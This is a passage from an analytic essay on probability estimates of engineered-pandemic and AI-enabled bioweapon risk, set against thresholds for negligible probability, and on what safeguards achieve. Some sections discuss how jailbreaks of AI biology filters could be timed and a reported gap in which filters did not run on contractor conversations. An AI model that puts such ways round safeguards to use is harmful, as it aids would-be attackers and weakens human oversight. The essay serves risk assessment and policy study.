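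The appendix's overall estimate is 1 in a billion per person per year, with a range from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 5 billion. The central figure is a thirtieth of the rate the table uses for people with science bachelor's degrees. Dividing the rates for all three groups by 30 lowers the annual chance of an epidemic to about 0.005% without AI and 0.035% with it. Both figures are far above one in a million, but someone who applied Buffon's cut-off of 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) to annual risks would ignore only the first.

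### How far the inputs would have to fall

The baseline would have to fall by a factor of 15 to reach 1 in 10,000 a year, and by a factor of 1,500 to reach 1 in a million. The table below shows what that would require if only one input changed. It gives the figures for PhDs, on the assumption that the other groups' figures fall in proportion. Righetti rated the evidence.

| Input | Evidence | Estimate | For 1 in 10,000 a year | For 1 in a million a year |
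|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | High | 150,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Able to make a virus | Low | 20% | 1.3% | 0.013% |
| Not stopped | Medium | 65% | 4.3% | 0.043% |
| Would try in a year | Low | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 5 billion |
| Attack becomes an epidemic | Low | 20% | 1.3% | 0.013% |

With AI, the reductions would have to be seven times as large, which means dividing by about 105 to reach 1 in 10,000 and by about 10,500 to reach 1 in a million.

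The estimate of the number of people is based on education and income statistics, so it is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of 15. The estimated share who would not be stopped is based on records of past plots. In one database, 10 of 48 people who sought a biological agent obtained one. Righetti uses higher rates because anyone capable of the laboratory work is probably more competent than the average plotter.

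The estimated chance that an attack becomes an epidemic is less well supported, and Righetti withholds part of the reasoning for security reasons. The estimate combines a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks the right one and an 80% chance that it then spreads. A sceptic could reasonably doubt the 40% figure, since experts disagree sharply about it. But to lower the baseline to 1 in 10,000 by changing that figure alone, the sceptic would have to be about 97% sure that no known design could cause an epidemic. To lower it to 1 in a million, they would have to be 99.97% sure.

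The number of deaths affects the expected toll but not these probabilities. Righetti bases that number on natural epidemics, whose average size depends heavily on the rare ones that kill more than 100 million people. Most of the estimates Righetti compares put the average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, or between 0.4 million and 1.1 million without those rare epidemics.

A sceptic could also bring the baseline down to one in a million by lowering four inputs by a factor of just over six each, and none of those reductions would be outlandish on its own. However, Righetti warned reviewers that people estimating a long chain of steps tend to forget that each estimate should assume the earlier steps have succeeded, which makes the product too small. Someone with the skill and patience to make a virus, for example, is more likely than most people to get past the other obstacles.

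As with the forecasts, the sceptic must allow for being wrong. Someone who gives 90% credence to the version with four reduced inputs and 10% to Righetti's baseline gets an overall probability of about 0.015% a year, or 1 in 6,600.

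## Estimates that an engineered pathogen could end humanity

Even a very deadly epidemic leaves most people alive. The average epidemic in Righetti's model kills 2.5 million people, or about one in 3,200. To end humanity, a pathogen would have to reach almost everyone, including isolated groups, and kill nearly all of them despite quarantine, medicine and rare genetic resistance. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) identifies only one mammal species that disease has wiped out, a rat on Christmas Island. Some human groups have come close to being wiped out. The Western Abenaki of North America lost 98% of their population after Europeans brought new diseases, but the same loss worldwide would leave 160 million people.

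No existing disease is lethal, contagious and untreatable enough to do this. The estimates below concern the chance that somebody engineers one that is.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about catastrophes and tried to persuade one another. According to a summary by the institute's Bridget Williams, the organisers kept the worst biological scenarios out of the debates because written arguments about them might have helped an attacker. Participants instead answered questions about those scenarios in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons.

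In the final survey, the median superforecaster put the chance that an engineered pathogen causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.01%, and the median biorisk expert put it at 1%. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. For a global catastrophe, in which an engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, the median was 0.8% among superforecasters and 3% among biorisk experts.

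The two groups therefore differed by a factor of about four on catastrophe and a factor of 100 on extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests that superforecasters expected about one catastrophe in 80 to end in extinction, while the experts expected one in three. These ratios are rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. But most of the disagreement seems to be about whether a catastrophe that had killed 800 million people would go on to kill almost everyone else. To leave only 5,000 survivors, a pathogen must kill all but one in every 1.6 million people. A one-in-three chance of that is surprisingly high, unless most of the catastrophes the experts imagined were attempts to kill everyone.

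The experts' figure comes from very few people. Fourteen biorisk experts began the tournament, eight of them graduate students, and seven completed the final survey. The institute recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk, so Williams expects them to be more worried than most people in biosecurity. The 73 superforecasters who completed the survey had good forecasting records, but mostly on questions that resolved within months or a few years.

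Williams also notes that the two groups gave fairly similar answers about particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory escapes and attacks by states or terrorists. Some people's overall estimates may have been inconsistent with their estimates for each route, or the experts may have been thinking of other routes, such as an AI system that releases a pathogen itself.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a higher figure, a 1-in-30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics within a century. An existential catastrophe includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, even if some people survive, so it should be more likely than extinction alone. In 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 0.17% chance that the world's population would fall by more than 95% by 2100.

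*Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of extinction at between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 100, though its summary starts the range at 1 in 10,000. The guide takes its range from the tournament, so it does not independently support the tournament's figures. The lower end may be the superforecasters' estimate for natural pathogens rather than engineered ones. Their total for both was 0.012%, and subtracting the 0.01% for engineered pathogens leaves 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000, for natural ones.

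### Forecasts that involve AI

All of these estimates cover pathogens made with or without AI's help, whether by terrorists, states or careless researchers. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Newer publications still depend on the 2022 tournament. In October 2026, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* ranked threats to health this century. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the commission found "extinction potential" in two of them, nuclear war followed by famine and the malicious use of AI, including to make new biological weapons. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the commission took its odds from the tournament, in which superforecasters gave a 0.4% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and AI specialists gave 3%. Those figures cover every way AI might kill everyone,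 so they are too broad to serve as estimates for AI-made biological weapons.

The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely to cause extinction this century. It left out mirror life because nobody can yet quantify the danger, so that omission is not evidence that the risk is low. Mirror bacteria would consist of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. Nobody has made any, but 38 scientists warned in December 2024 that they might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

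The newest expert forecasts come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's estimates of the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity under two scenarios for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimates without assuming either scenario, along with the median forecasts of four leading AI models on a similar question.

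| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Without an assumption about progress, the experts' forecasts amount to 0.07% or 0.08% a year over all three periods. But they are not specific to biology, and they include catastrophes far short of extinction. The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and mentioned deliberate weaponisation by people less often.

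Suppose, for illustration, that engineered pathogens account for a tenth of the 5%. The chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 is then 0.5%. If one in 80 of these catastrophes ends in extinction, based on the superforecasters' medians, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 16,000. With the experts' figure of one in three, it is about 1 in 600.

### Three models from 2017

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk of extinction from biological weapons in three ways. They described the results as first guesses, useful for comparing orders of magnitude.

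The first estimate comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. People who attend such a conference are probably more worried than most, and the results were not adjusted for who chose to answer.

The second estimate starts with a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific of research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The study put the annual chance that an accident in such research in the United States causes a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, which the study considered about as serious a risk. They then multiplied it by four, on the assumption that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. This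 gives a chance of between 0.016% and 0.8% a year. Finally, they assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity, either directly or through a permanent collapse:

0.016% × 1/10,000 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ a year

0.8% × 1/10,000 = 8 × 10⁻⁷ a year

These are the lowest of the published estimates discussed here, mainly because of the 1 in 10,000 figure used in the last step. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call that figure "somewhat arbitrary" and excessively conservative. The Gryphon study doesn't support it or any other value. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, points out that the study never mentions existential risk and models at most 80 million deaths. If the right figure were 1 in 100, the risk would be 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁵ a year. If it were 1 in 10 million, the risk would be 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ to 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, close to the 10⁻¹⁰ that Lewis considers reasonably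 Pascalian.

The same step can be added to Righetti's model of lone attackers, which does separate out the effect of AI. Righetti puts the annual chance of an epidemic at 0.15% without AI and 1.0% with it. If each epidemic had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, the annual extinction risks would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, so AI would add a little under one in a million a year. Even this may be too high, because most of Righetti's epidemics would be far smaller than a global pandemic.

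The third estimate extends the record of past attacks to much larger ones. Earlier research had found that the casualties of chemical and biological terrorism roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size makes an attack about three times less likely. If every attack kills at least one person, the chance that an attack kills at least x people is

P(x) = x^(−0.5)

The probability P that an attack kills at least five billion people is about 0.000014, or 1 in 71,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack this large leads to extinction, which gives an extinction risk of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year. They made a similar calculation for war, with an exponent of −0.41 and a new war every two years. They assumed that biological weapons would account for a tenth of the wars that kill five billion people, and that a tenth of those would end in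 extinction. The resulting extinction risk is 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

The assumed rate of one attack a year is too high for this formula. Millett and Snyder-Beattie counted 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014, and only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone. A rate of one deadly attack about every forty years would lower the terrorism estimate to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸. The underlying data also seem to include injuries, since Millett and Snyder-Beattie's example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties is by Aum Shinrikyo, whose attacks killed 22 people in all.

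Another problem is that the formula extends the pattern to attacks a billion times as large as the anthrax letters, which killed five people. Over that range, small changes in the exponent greatly change the estimate. An exponent of −0.6 would divide it by nine, and −0.4 would multiply it by nine. For a toll of 100,000 deaths, the formula gives a probability of 1 in 316 a year, almost the same as the forecasters' 0.3%, but this may well be a coincidence.

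The second and third estimates also conflict. Under the power law, a pandemic that has already killed ten million people has a 1-in-22 chance of killing five billion. With the assumed 10% chance of extinction after that, about one in 220 pandemics that kill ten million people would end humanity, compared with one in 10,000 in the second estimate. The second estimate is therefore conservative relative to the power law, but that is reassuring only if the power law still holds for pandemics far larger than any on record.

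### The value of a 1% reduction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie then asked what it would be worth to lower these risks. They considered a $250 billion programme to bring the world's health systems up to minimum international standards for a century, and assumed that it would reduce the risk of extinction by 1% of its original level. The cost of saving one year of life is

C / (N × L × R)

where C is the $250 billion, N the expected number of extinctions in a century, L the number of life-years lost and R the 1% reduction. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise be alive at any time for the next 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted. That makes 1.6 × 10¹⁶ life-years, or 160 trillion lives of a hundred years each, which they rounded to 10¹⁶ life-years.

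With the highest estimate from the pathogen research, N is 0.00008 and a life-year costs about $31. With the lowest estimate, a life-year costs about $1,600. The cost is $18 to $50 using the power law and $0.125 to $5 using the survey. By comparison, they found that using the same programme to prevent biological attacks that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year, even though they assumed it would prevent a fifth of the deaths.

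These results depend heavily on the value given to people who do not yet exist. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discounted future benefits and costs by 5% a year, which gives very little weight to anyone born centuries from now, the cost of saving a year of life rose to between $330,000 and $16 million in the estimate based on pathogen research, and to between $190,000 and $500,000 in the one based on the power law. Rich countries typically consider up to $100,000 per life-year reasonable for health care. Only the estimate based on the survey was below that, at $1,300 to $52,000.

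They concluded that if the annual risk of extinction is above 1 in 10,000, preventing it is worthwhile even for people concerned only with the near term. Their figures suggest a much lower threshold. At a 5% discount rate, saving a life-year costs $100,000 when the annual risk is about 2.6 in a million. That risk is twice the superforecasters' estimate and about a fiftieth of the biorisk experts'.

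The case for the programme most resembles fanatical reasoning when N comes from the pathogen research. The probability of the event is then between 1.6 and 80 in a million per century. The programme would cost $250 billion and reduce that probability by a hundredth, which is between 0.016 and 0.8 in a million. Such a small reduction justifies the cost only if the future contains an enormous number of people.

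### Thorstad on the size of the future

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) mostly accepts the probabilities in these models for the sake of argument but disputes the number of life-years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie model spending that protects humanity for one century, but they count all 1.6 million years of humanity's future as saved. Surviving one biological threat does not guarantee such a long future if other dangers could still end humanity.

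Suppose the total risk of extinction from all causes is r in every century. An extinction averted now then saves an average of 1/r centuries of human life, including the current one. If r is 20%, that is five centuries, and if r is 1%, it is a hundred. A century with ten billion people contains 10¹² life-years, so a programme that reduces the biological risk b by 1% for one century saves

10¹² × 0.01b / r

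life-years in expectation. With r at 20%, the stake falls from 10¹⁶ life-years to 5 × 10¹², a factor of 2,000.

The table shows the cost of a life-year under the original assumptions and with Thorstad's two levels of total risk. It uses the survey's correct lower figure of 0.05%, which Thorstad's own table misprints as 0.5%. The last column lowers the survey's upper figure for biological risk from 2% to 1%, because biological risk can't exceed total risk.

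| Model | Biological risk per century | Original cost | Total risk 20% | Total risk 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $250 to $10,000 | $25 to $500 |
| Power law | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |
| Pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |

Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. The programme costs less than that for only part of the survey's range, and only when the total risk is 1%. People who think humanity's other dangers are large therefore have less reason to fund it, because those dangers would probably cut the future short anyway.

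This weakens the case for anyone who thinks extinction is likely from many causes, but a high enough biological risk can make up for it. Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six. With that as r and 1 in 30 as b, the programme costs about $125 per life-year, almost the same as the charities. The average future saved is only six centuries long, so the result doesn't depend on an astronomically long future.

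The main reply is that the risk may not stay constant. If this period is unusually dangerous and humanity will later become very safe, surviving this century may secure most of the 1.6 million years. Thorstad acknowledges that this "time of perils" hypothesis would keep the value of preventing extinction high, but argues against it elsewhere. Even with only a 1% chance that surviving this century secures 10¹⁶ life-years, the cost per life-year is at most 100 times the original estimate, or between $3,100 and $160,000 for the pathogen research.

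But for even a 37% chance of surviving another million years, the total risk would have to average 1 in 10,000 per century, which is less than the superforecasters gave for engineered pathogens alone. Relying on a one-in-a-billion chance that the risk will be that low would bring back the fanaticism objection.

Thorstad also doubts that ten billion people will be alive at any given time. If the average woman has 1.66 children in the long run, as some demographers expect, the population will shrink, and only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Thirty billion lives of a hundred years each contain 3 × 10¹² life-years. Even with no other risks, saving a life-year would then cost about $100,000 to $5 million on the pathogen-research estimates. Thorstad accepts that birth rates may recover over such a long period, but a recovery to ten billion people for a million years is only one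 of many possibilities. If the low projection is right, the future lives lost to extinction would be only a few times as many as the present lives lost, too few for the astronomical stakes that the fanaticism objection assumes.

### Whether Ord's one in 30 is an exaggeration

In *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad disputes the probability itself. He argues that Ord shows only that biotechnology is spreading, that laboratories have accidents and that a few groups have wanted to kill on a large scale. Sceptical experts accept most of this without concluding that extinction is at all likely. Ord describes a Soviet programme with 9,000 scientists and tonnes of smallpox and plague, but Thorstad cites an expert who thinks the programme never produced a weapon that could have changed the outcome of a battle. Thorstad also rejects the view, held by Ord and by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, that Aum Shinrikyo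 sought to destroy humanity.

Some of this evidence is less relevant than it seems. The Soviet programme was meant to produce weapons that an army could use, and failure to make them doesn't show how hard it would be to make something that nobody could control. Thorstad also quotes a study's prediction that a bioterrorist attack would involve an imperfect strain, crude equipment and relatively few casualties. That is probably true of most attacks, but an extinction estimate concerns the worst ones.

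Thorstad had criticised Ord's separate estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics by saying that nobody would expect an existential catastrophe in 10,000 repetitions of COVID-19. A reader of the post replied that one should imagine 10,000 different pandemics, some of them far more lethal. The reader also noted that Ord's estimates run to the end of the century, so what amateur biologists can do in 2023 is weak evidence of what they could do in 2085.

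Thorstad is right that Ord's evidence doesn't favour 1 in 30 over 1 in 300 or 1 in 3,000, but that doesn't show that the probability is minute. Thorstad mentions that risks can be as small as 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻⁵⁰ and considers extinction through terrorism astronomically unlikely before looking at the evidence. To keep an overall estimate of 10⁻²⁰, a person would have to put the chance that the superforecasters' 0.01% is right at no more than 10⁻¹⁶. Hardly anyone can be that sure the superforecasters are wrong when experts on the subject disagree by a factor of 100.

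### Where the estimates fall among the cut-offs

The next table converts each estimate to an annual and a hundred-year figure, assuming a constant risk. The last two columns give the highest threshold each estimate exceeds, among those proposed for negligible or Pascalian probabilities. "One in a million" covers both Lewis's threshold and Borel's limit for an individual, and 10⁻¹⁰ is Lewis's lower figure.

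| Estimate | Per year | Per century | Exceeds, per year | Exceeds, per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction or existential catastrophe** | | | | |
| Ord | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3% | Buffon | Nicolaus Bernoulli |
| 2008 survey | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2% | Buffon | Buffon |
| Tournament, biorisk experts | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3% | Buffon | Buffon |
| Power law, terrorism | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.014% | One in a million | Buffon |
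| Tournament, superforecasters | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.013% | One in a million | Buffon |
| Pathogen research, highest | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.008% | 10⁻¹⁰ | Daniel Bernoulli |
| Power law, war | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.005% | 10⁻¹⁰ | Daniel Bernoulli |
| Pathogen research, lowest | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00016% | 10⁻¹⁰ | One in a million |
| **More than 10% of humanity killed** | | | | |
| 2026 panel, any AI-related cause | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.7% | Buffon | Nicolaus Bernoulli |
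| Tournament, biorisk experts | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.8% | Buffon | Nicolaus Bernoulli |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0% | Buffon | Buffon |

The lower end of 80,000 Hours' range, 1 in 50,000 per century, is 2 × 10⁻⁷ a year and falls between the last two extinction estimates.

Every estimate is above one in a million per century, which is surely a reasonable period for judging the survival of a species. None of these risks is therefore Pascalian by Lewis's test, though the lowest estimate is only 1.6 times the threshold. Per year, the estimates for pathogen research and for war fall below one in a million. The superforecasters' annual figure is just above one in a million, so a small change in their forecast could put it below.

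All of these estimates are above the much lower cut-offs. The smallest annual figure is 160 times as large as 10⁻¹⁰ and about 30 million times as large as Monton's 1 in 2 quadrillion. A sceptic would have to replace the assumed 1 in 10,000 with 1 in 1.6 million to bring the lower end of the pathogen-research range down to 10⁻¹⁰ a year, and with 1 in 80 million to bring the upper end down to that level.

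Those replacements might seem as plausible as the original, since all of them are guesses. Even so, Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that doubt about a very low estimate usually raises the overall risk. If 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 80 million are equally likely to be right, the average is still about 1 in 20,000.

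## What one safeguard, company or person can change

The probability of an event only sets an upper limit on the difference a precaution can make, because no precaution can remove more risk than there is. If the risk is 1%, a precaution might reduce it by a full percentage point or by almost nothing. Someone who accepts all the forecasts can therefore still argue that a particular safeguard, company or employee changes the risk too little to count.

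### Two safeguards and 0.85 percentage points

In its 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts how safeguards would affect the risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place, close to the 0.3% baseline.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes both safeguards. One requires developers to keep the most advanced models proprietary, so that outsiders can't download them, and to defend them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions. The other requires suppliers of synthetic DNA in the major economies, by law, to check their customers and orders. The experts also expected the two safeguards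 together to bring the risk close to the baseline in a milder scenario, where AI enabled only a tenth of non-experts to make the virus.

In the more severe scenario, the safeguards reduce the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, or about 1 in 118. That is roughly nine-tenths of the increase attributed to AI, and it would save at least 850 lives a year in expectation. The figure is rough and depends on the scenario. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI helps beginners that much, and that the safeguards make no difference if it doesn't, should expect a reduction of only 0.085 points.

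The 0.4% forecast is for both safeguards together, so estimating the effect of each requires an assumption about how they interact. If they work independently and each removes the same fraction of the extra 0.95 percentage points of risk, that fraction must be about 68%. Whichever safeguard is adopted first then lowers the risk by 0.64 points, and the second lowers it by only 0.21. If an attacker could get around either safeguard when the other was missing, the first would achieve almost nothing and the second would achieve nearly all of the 0.85-point reduction. A legislator deciding whether to require DNA screening therefore needs to know what AI developers are already doing.

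### How one company assessed its own contribution

In the February 2026 edition of its *Risk Report*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, considered whether individuals or small groups might use its models to make known chemical or biological weapons. It called its contribution to the risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible". It used this label both for the risk its models add to that from other developers' models and for the risk that would exist if every developer had similar models and practices.

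Anthropic justified its safeguards by the size of the possible harm. It acknowledged that chemical and biological attacks have been rare and have caused few casualties. Citing Righetti's model, it said AI could make them materially more likely, though this was highly uncertain, and concluded that the potential damage was enough to warrant action. This is expected-value reasoning, but it compares the possible harm with COVID-19, which cost trillions of dollars, and doesn't depend on counting future generations.

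The evidence on how much the models would help an attacker was mixed. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the score of those who had only the internet, but every participant made critical errors. Anthropic also pointed out that it is hard to tell from such scores how much a model would help with a real project lasting months.

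The length of such a project affects how much a filter achieves. Anthropic had earlier expected highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in five to ten, and by February it knew of none from the previous six months. If an attacker needs advice on dozens of occasions, a filter that fails one day in ten may still ruin most attempts. But if one long session is enough, the attacker only has to wait for a day when the filter fails. Anthropic thought the first case more likely but said it could not be confident.

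In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological filters had not run on conversations with outside contractors who rated and tested the models. About 50,000 people had this access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges, which the February assessment had overlooked.

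Anthropic used a Claude model to search the conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 as high-risk, but all except 62 came from the company's own teams or safety tests. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have served either legitimate research or weapons work.

We can infer little from this result about whether the filters are useful. Even at the highest rate in Righetti's model, 0.3 attempts per million people a year, a group of 50,000 would produce about 0.015 attempts in a year. We would therefore expect to find no attackers among them, with or without filters, unless attackers had sought out the work. Anthropic conceded that an attacker could probably have been hired. The company thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but was more worried that similar gaps might remain undiscovered.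 Even if a filter removes nine-tenths of the risk from the conversations it screens, any estimate of the difference it makes has to allow for conversations it fails to screen.

Neither "low" nor "very low" has a strict definition, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out in a commentary on the August edition. For a different danger, the development of new weapons by well-resourced groups, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic gives each group a 1% to 10% chance of trying and each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success. If an attempt succeeds, the chance that the weapon is released, deliberately or not, is 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. With about ten such groups, the total would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range of overall estimates Mowshowitz reports.

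Mowshowitz thinks the real risk is higher, partly because accidental releases have happened before. These estimates are for the probability of the event, so they don't show how much of the risk Anthropic could remove. The company expects that such a weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, but considers it implausible that a pathogen alone would cause human extinction. So its case for precautions doesn't depend on an astronomical stake here either.

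The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also changed the company's threshold for these new weapons from AI that could "significantly help" an attacker to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may already give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. When Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5.1, it said it was somewhat uncertain about its judgment on novel weapons and kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous version.

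Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some of which involved biology. The company blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Nobody knows whether the research was meant for weapons, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, although a military institution was doing the kind of work that can make pathogens more dangerous. None of the biological cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

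These cases are evidence that people seek such help, but weaker evidence that blocking them prevented an attack. Even if the scientists did want a weapon, they may have learned nothing from Claude that they couldn't find elsewhere. The military case is also weak evidence of how often the lone attackers in Righetti's model would try.

### From an industry to one employee

The table illustrates how the experts' cut of 0.85 percentage points could be divided among companies, measures and employees. It treats AI developers and DNA suppliers as one industry and assumes that the epidemic would kill exactly 100,000 people. Using invented fractions, it supposes that one company is responsible for a tenth of the cut, that one of its measures supplies a tenth of the company's share, and that a thousand employees contribute equally to that measure.

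| Contributor | Difference made per year | As odds | Lives saved per year in expectation | Cut-offs that exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industry | 8.5 × 10⁻³ | 1 in 118 | 850 | Nicolaus Bernoulli |
| One company | 8.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 1,180 | 85 | Nicolaus Bernoulli |
| One measure | 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 11,800 | 8.5 | Nicolaus Bernoulli, Buffon |
| One employee | 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 11.8 million | 0.0085 | Nicolaus Bernoulli, Buffon, Daniel Bernoulli, Condorcet, Borel for an individual |

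The probability for the company is above Buffon's cut-off, but the probability for the measure is below it. The measure is still above the cut-offs of Daniel Bernoulli and Condorcet, and above Borel's and Lewis's one in a million, while the employee's contribution is below all of these. That contribution is still 850 times the 10⁻¹⁰ that Lewis considers reasonably Pascalian, and 170 million times Monton's cut-off.

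An employee who does the same job for twelve years lowers the probability of an epidemic by a total of just over one in a million, so even in this last case, whether the figure falls below one in a million depends on the period counted. The expected benefit also depends on the death toll. If the epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, the average in Righetti's model, the employee saves about 0.2 lives a year in expectation, or six over a thirty-year career.

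It is not obvious that a cut-off should apply to these differences. If the employee's work disappeared, the risk of an epidemic would rise from 0.4% to 0.4000085%, and a tail discounter with a cut-off of one in a million would count that increase in full, because both risks are above the cut-off. The discounter would ignore the employee's contribution only by treating "an epidemic happens because this person's work was missing" as a separate outcome, which splits the risk as the official did with the flood.

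The company's share is the least certain of the invented fractions. If nine in ten of the people it blocks get the same help from a competitor's model, the company makes a difference of 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 8.5 × 10⁻⁴. Anthropic's distinction between the risk it adds and the risk across the industry reflects this problem. A law that binds every developer avoids this problem, which is one reason an industry-wide safeguard can achieve more than the sum of what each company would achieve alone. But a company can make a larger difference than its share suggests if others copy it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed the gap in its filters partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gap in theirs.

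### The price of a pint

A critic can extend the chain beyond the employee to the person who repairs the employee's laptop or sells them lunch. If the stake is large enough, even those contributions seem to matter more than anything else those people could do. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* turns this idea into a Pascal's mugging, using a story about an engineered disease.

The mugger tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will end humanity. The brewery that makes his beer also develops vaccines, but it is £2 short on its electricity bill, and one more pint would keep the laboratory running. He puts the probability of the plague at one in a billion and, if the plague is real, the probability of the rest of the story at one in a million. So the pint has a one-in-a-quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) chance of saving humanity. The mugger has already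 persuaded him that ten quadrillion people could live over the next billion years, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

Pascal objects that humanity is 99% likely to die out before the billion years are over. The mugger simply divides by a hundred and still gets a tenth of a life, which is 2,000 days at the dialogue's figure of 20,000 days per life. (The mugger makes it 200, an arithmetical slip that hurts his own case.)

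Pascal concedes too much here, because humanity has even a 1% chance of lasting a billion years only if the total risk of extinction averages about 1 in 2 million per century or less. With Thorstad's figure of 20% per century and the mugger's population of a billion, averting the plague would save about five billion lives in expectation, and the pint would save 0.000005 of a life.

The employee and the pint are alike in how little each is likely to contribute. If the plague is real, the pint has a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive, and the employee supplies one part in 100,000 of the industry's cut. The main difference is the size of the risk. The safeguards remove a risk of 1 in 118, while Pascal has only the word of a stranger who wants a drink and gives the plague a probability of one in a billion.

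The size of the stake makes up for this. If the plague would kill only 100,000 people, the pint would cost £20 billion per expected life saved. If it would kill all eight billion people now alive, the figure would be £250,000, still far more than a malaria charity needs to save a child. The pint is a bargain only if the mugger counts the ten quadrillion future people, whereas the employee's figure of 0.0085 lives a year doesn't depend on counting any.

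A very low cut-off doesn't protect Pascal. His probability of one in a quadrillion equals Borel's limit for humanity and is twice Monton's cut-off, so someone using Monton's cut-off would count it and buy the pint. Lewis's figure of 10⁻¹⁰ would exclude it, but he didn't propose that figure as a cut-off.

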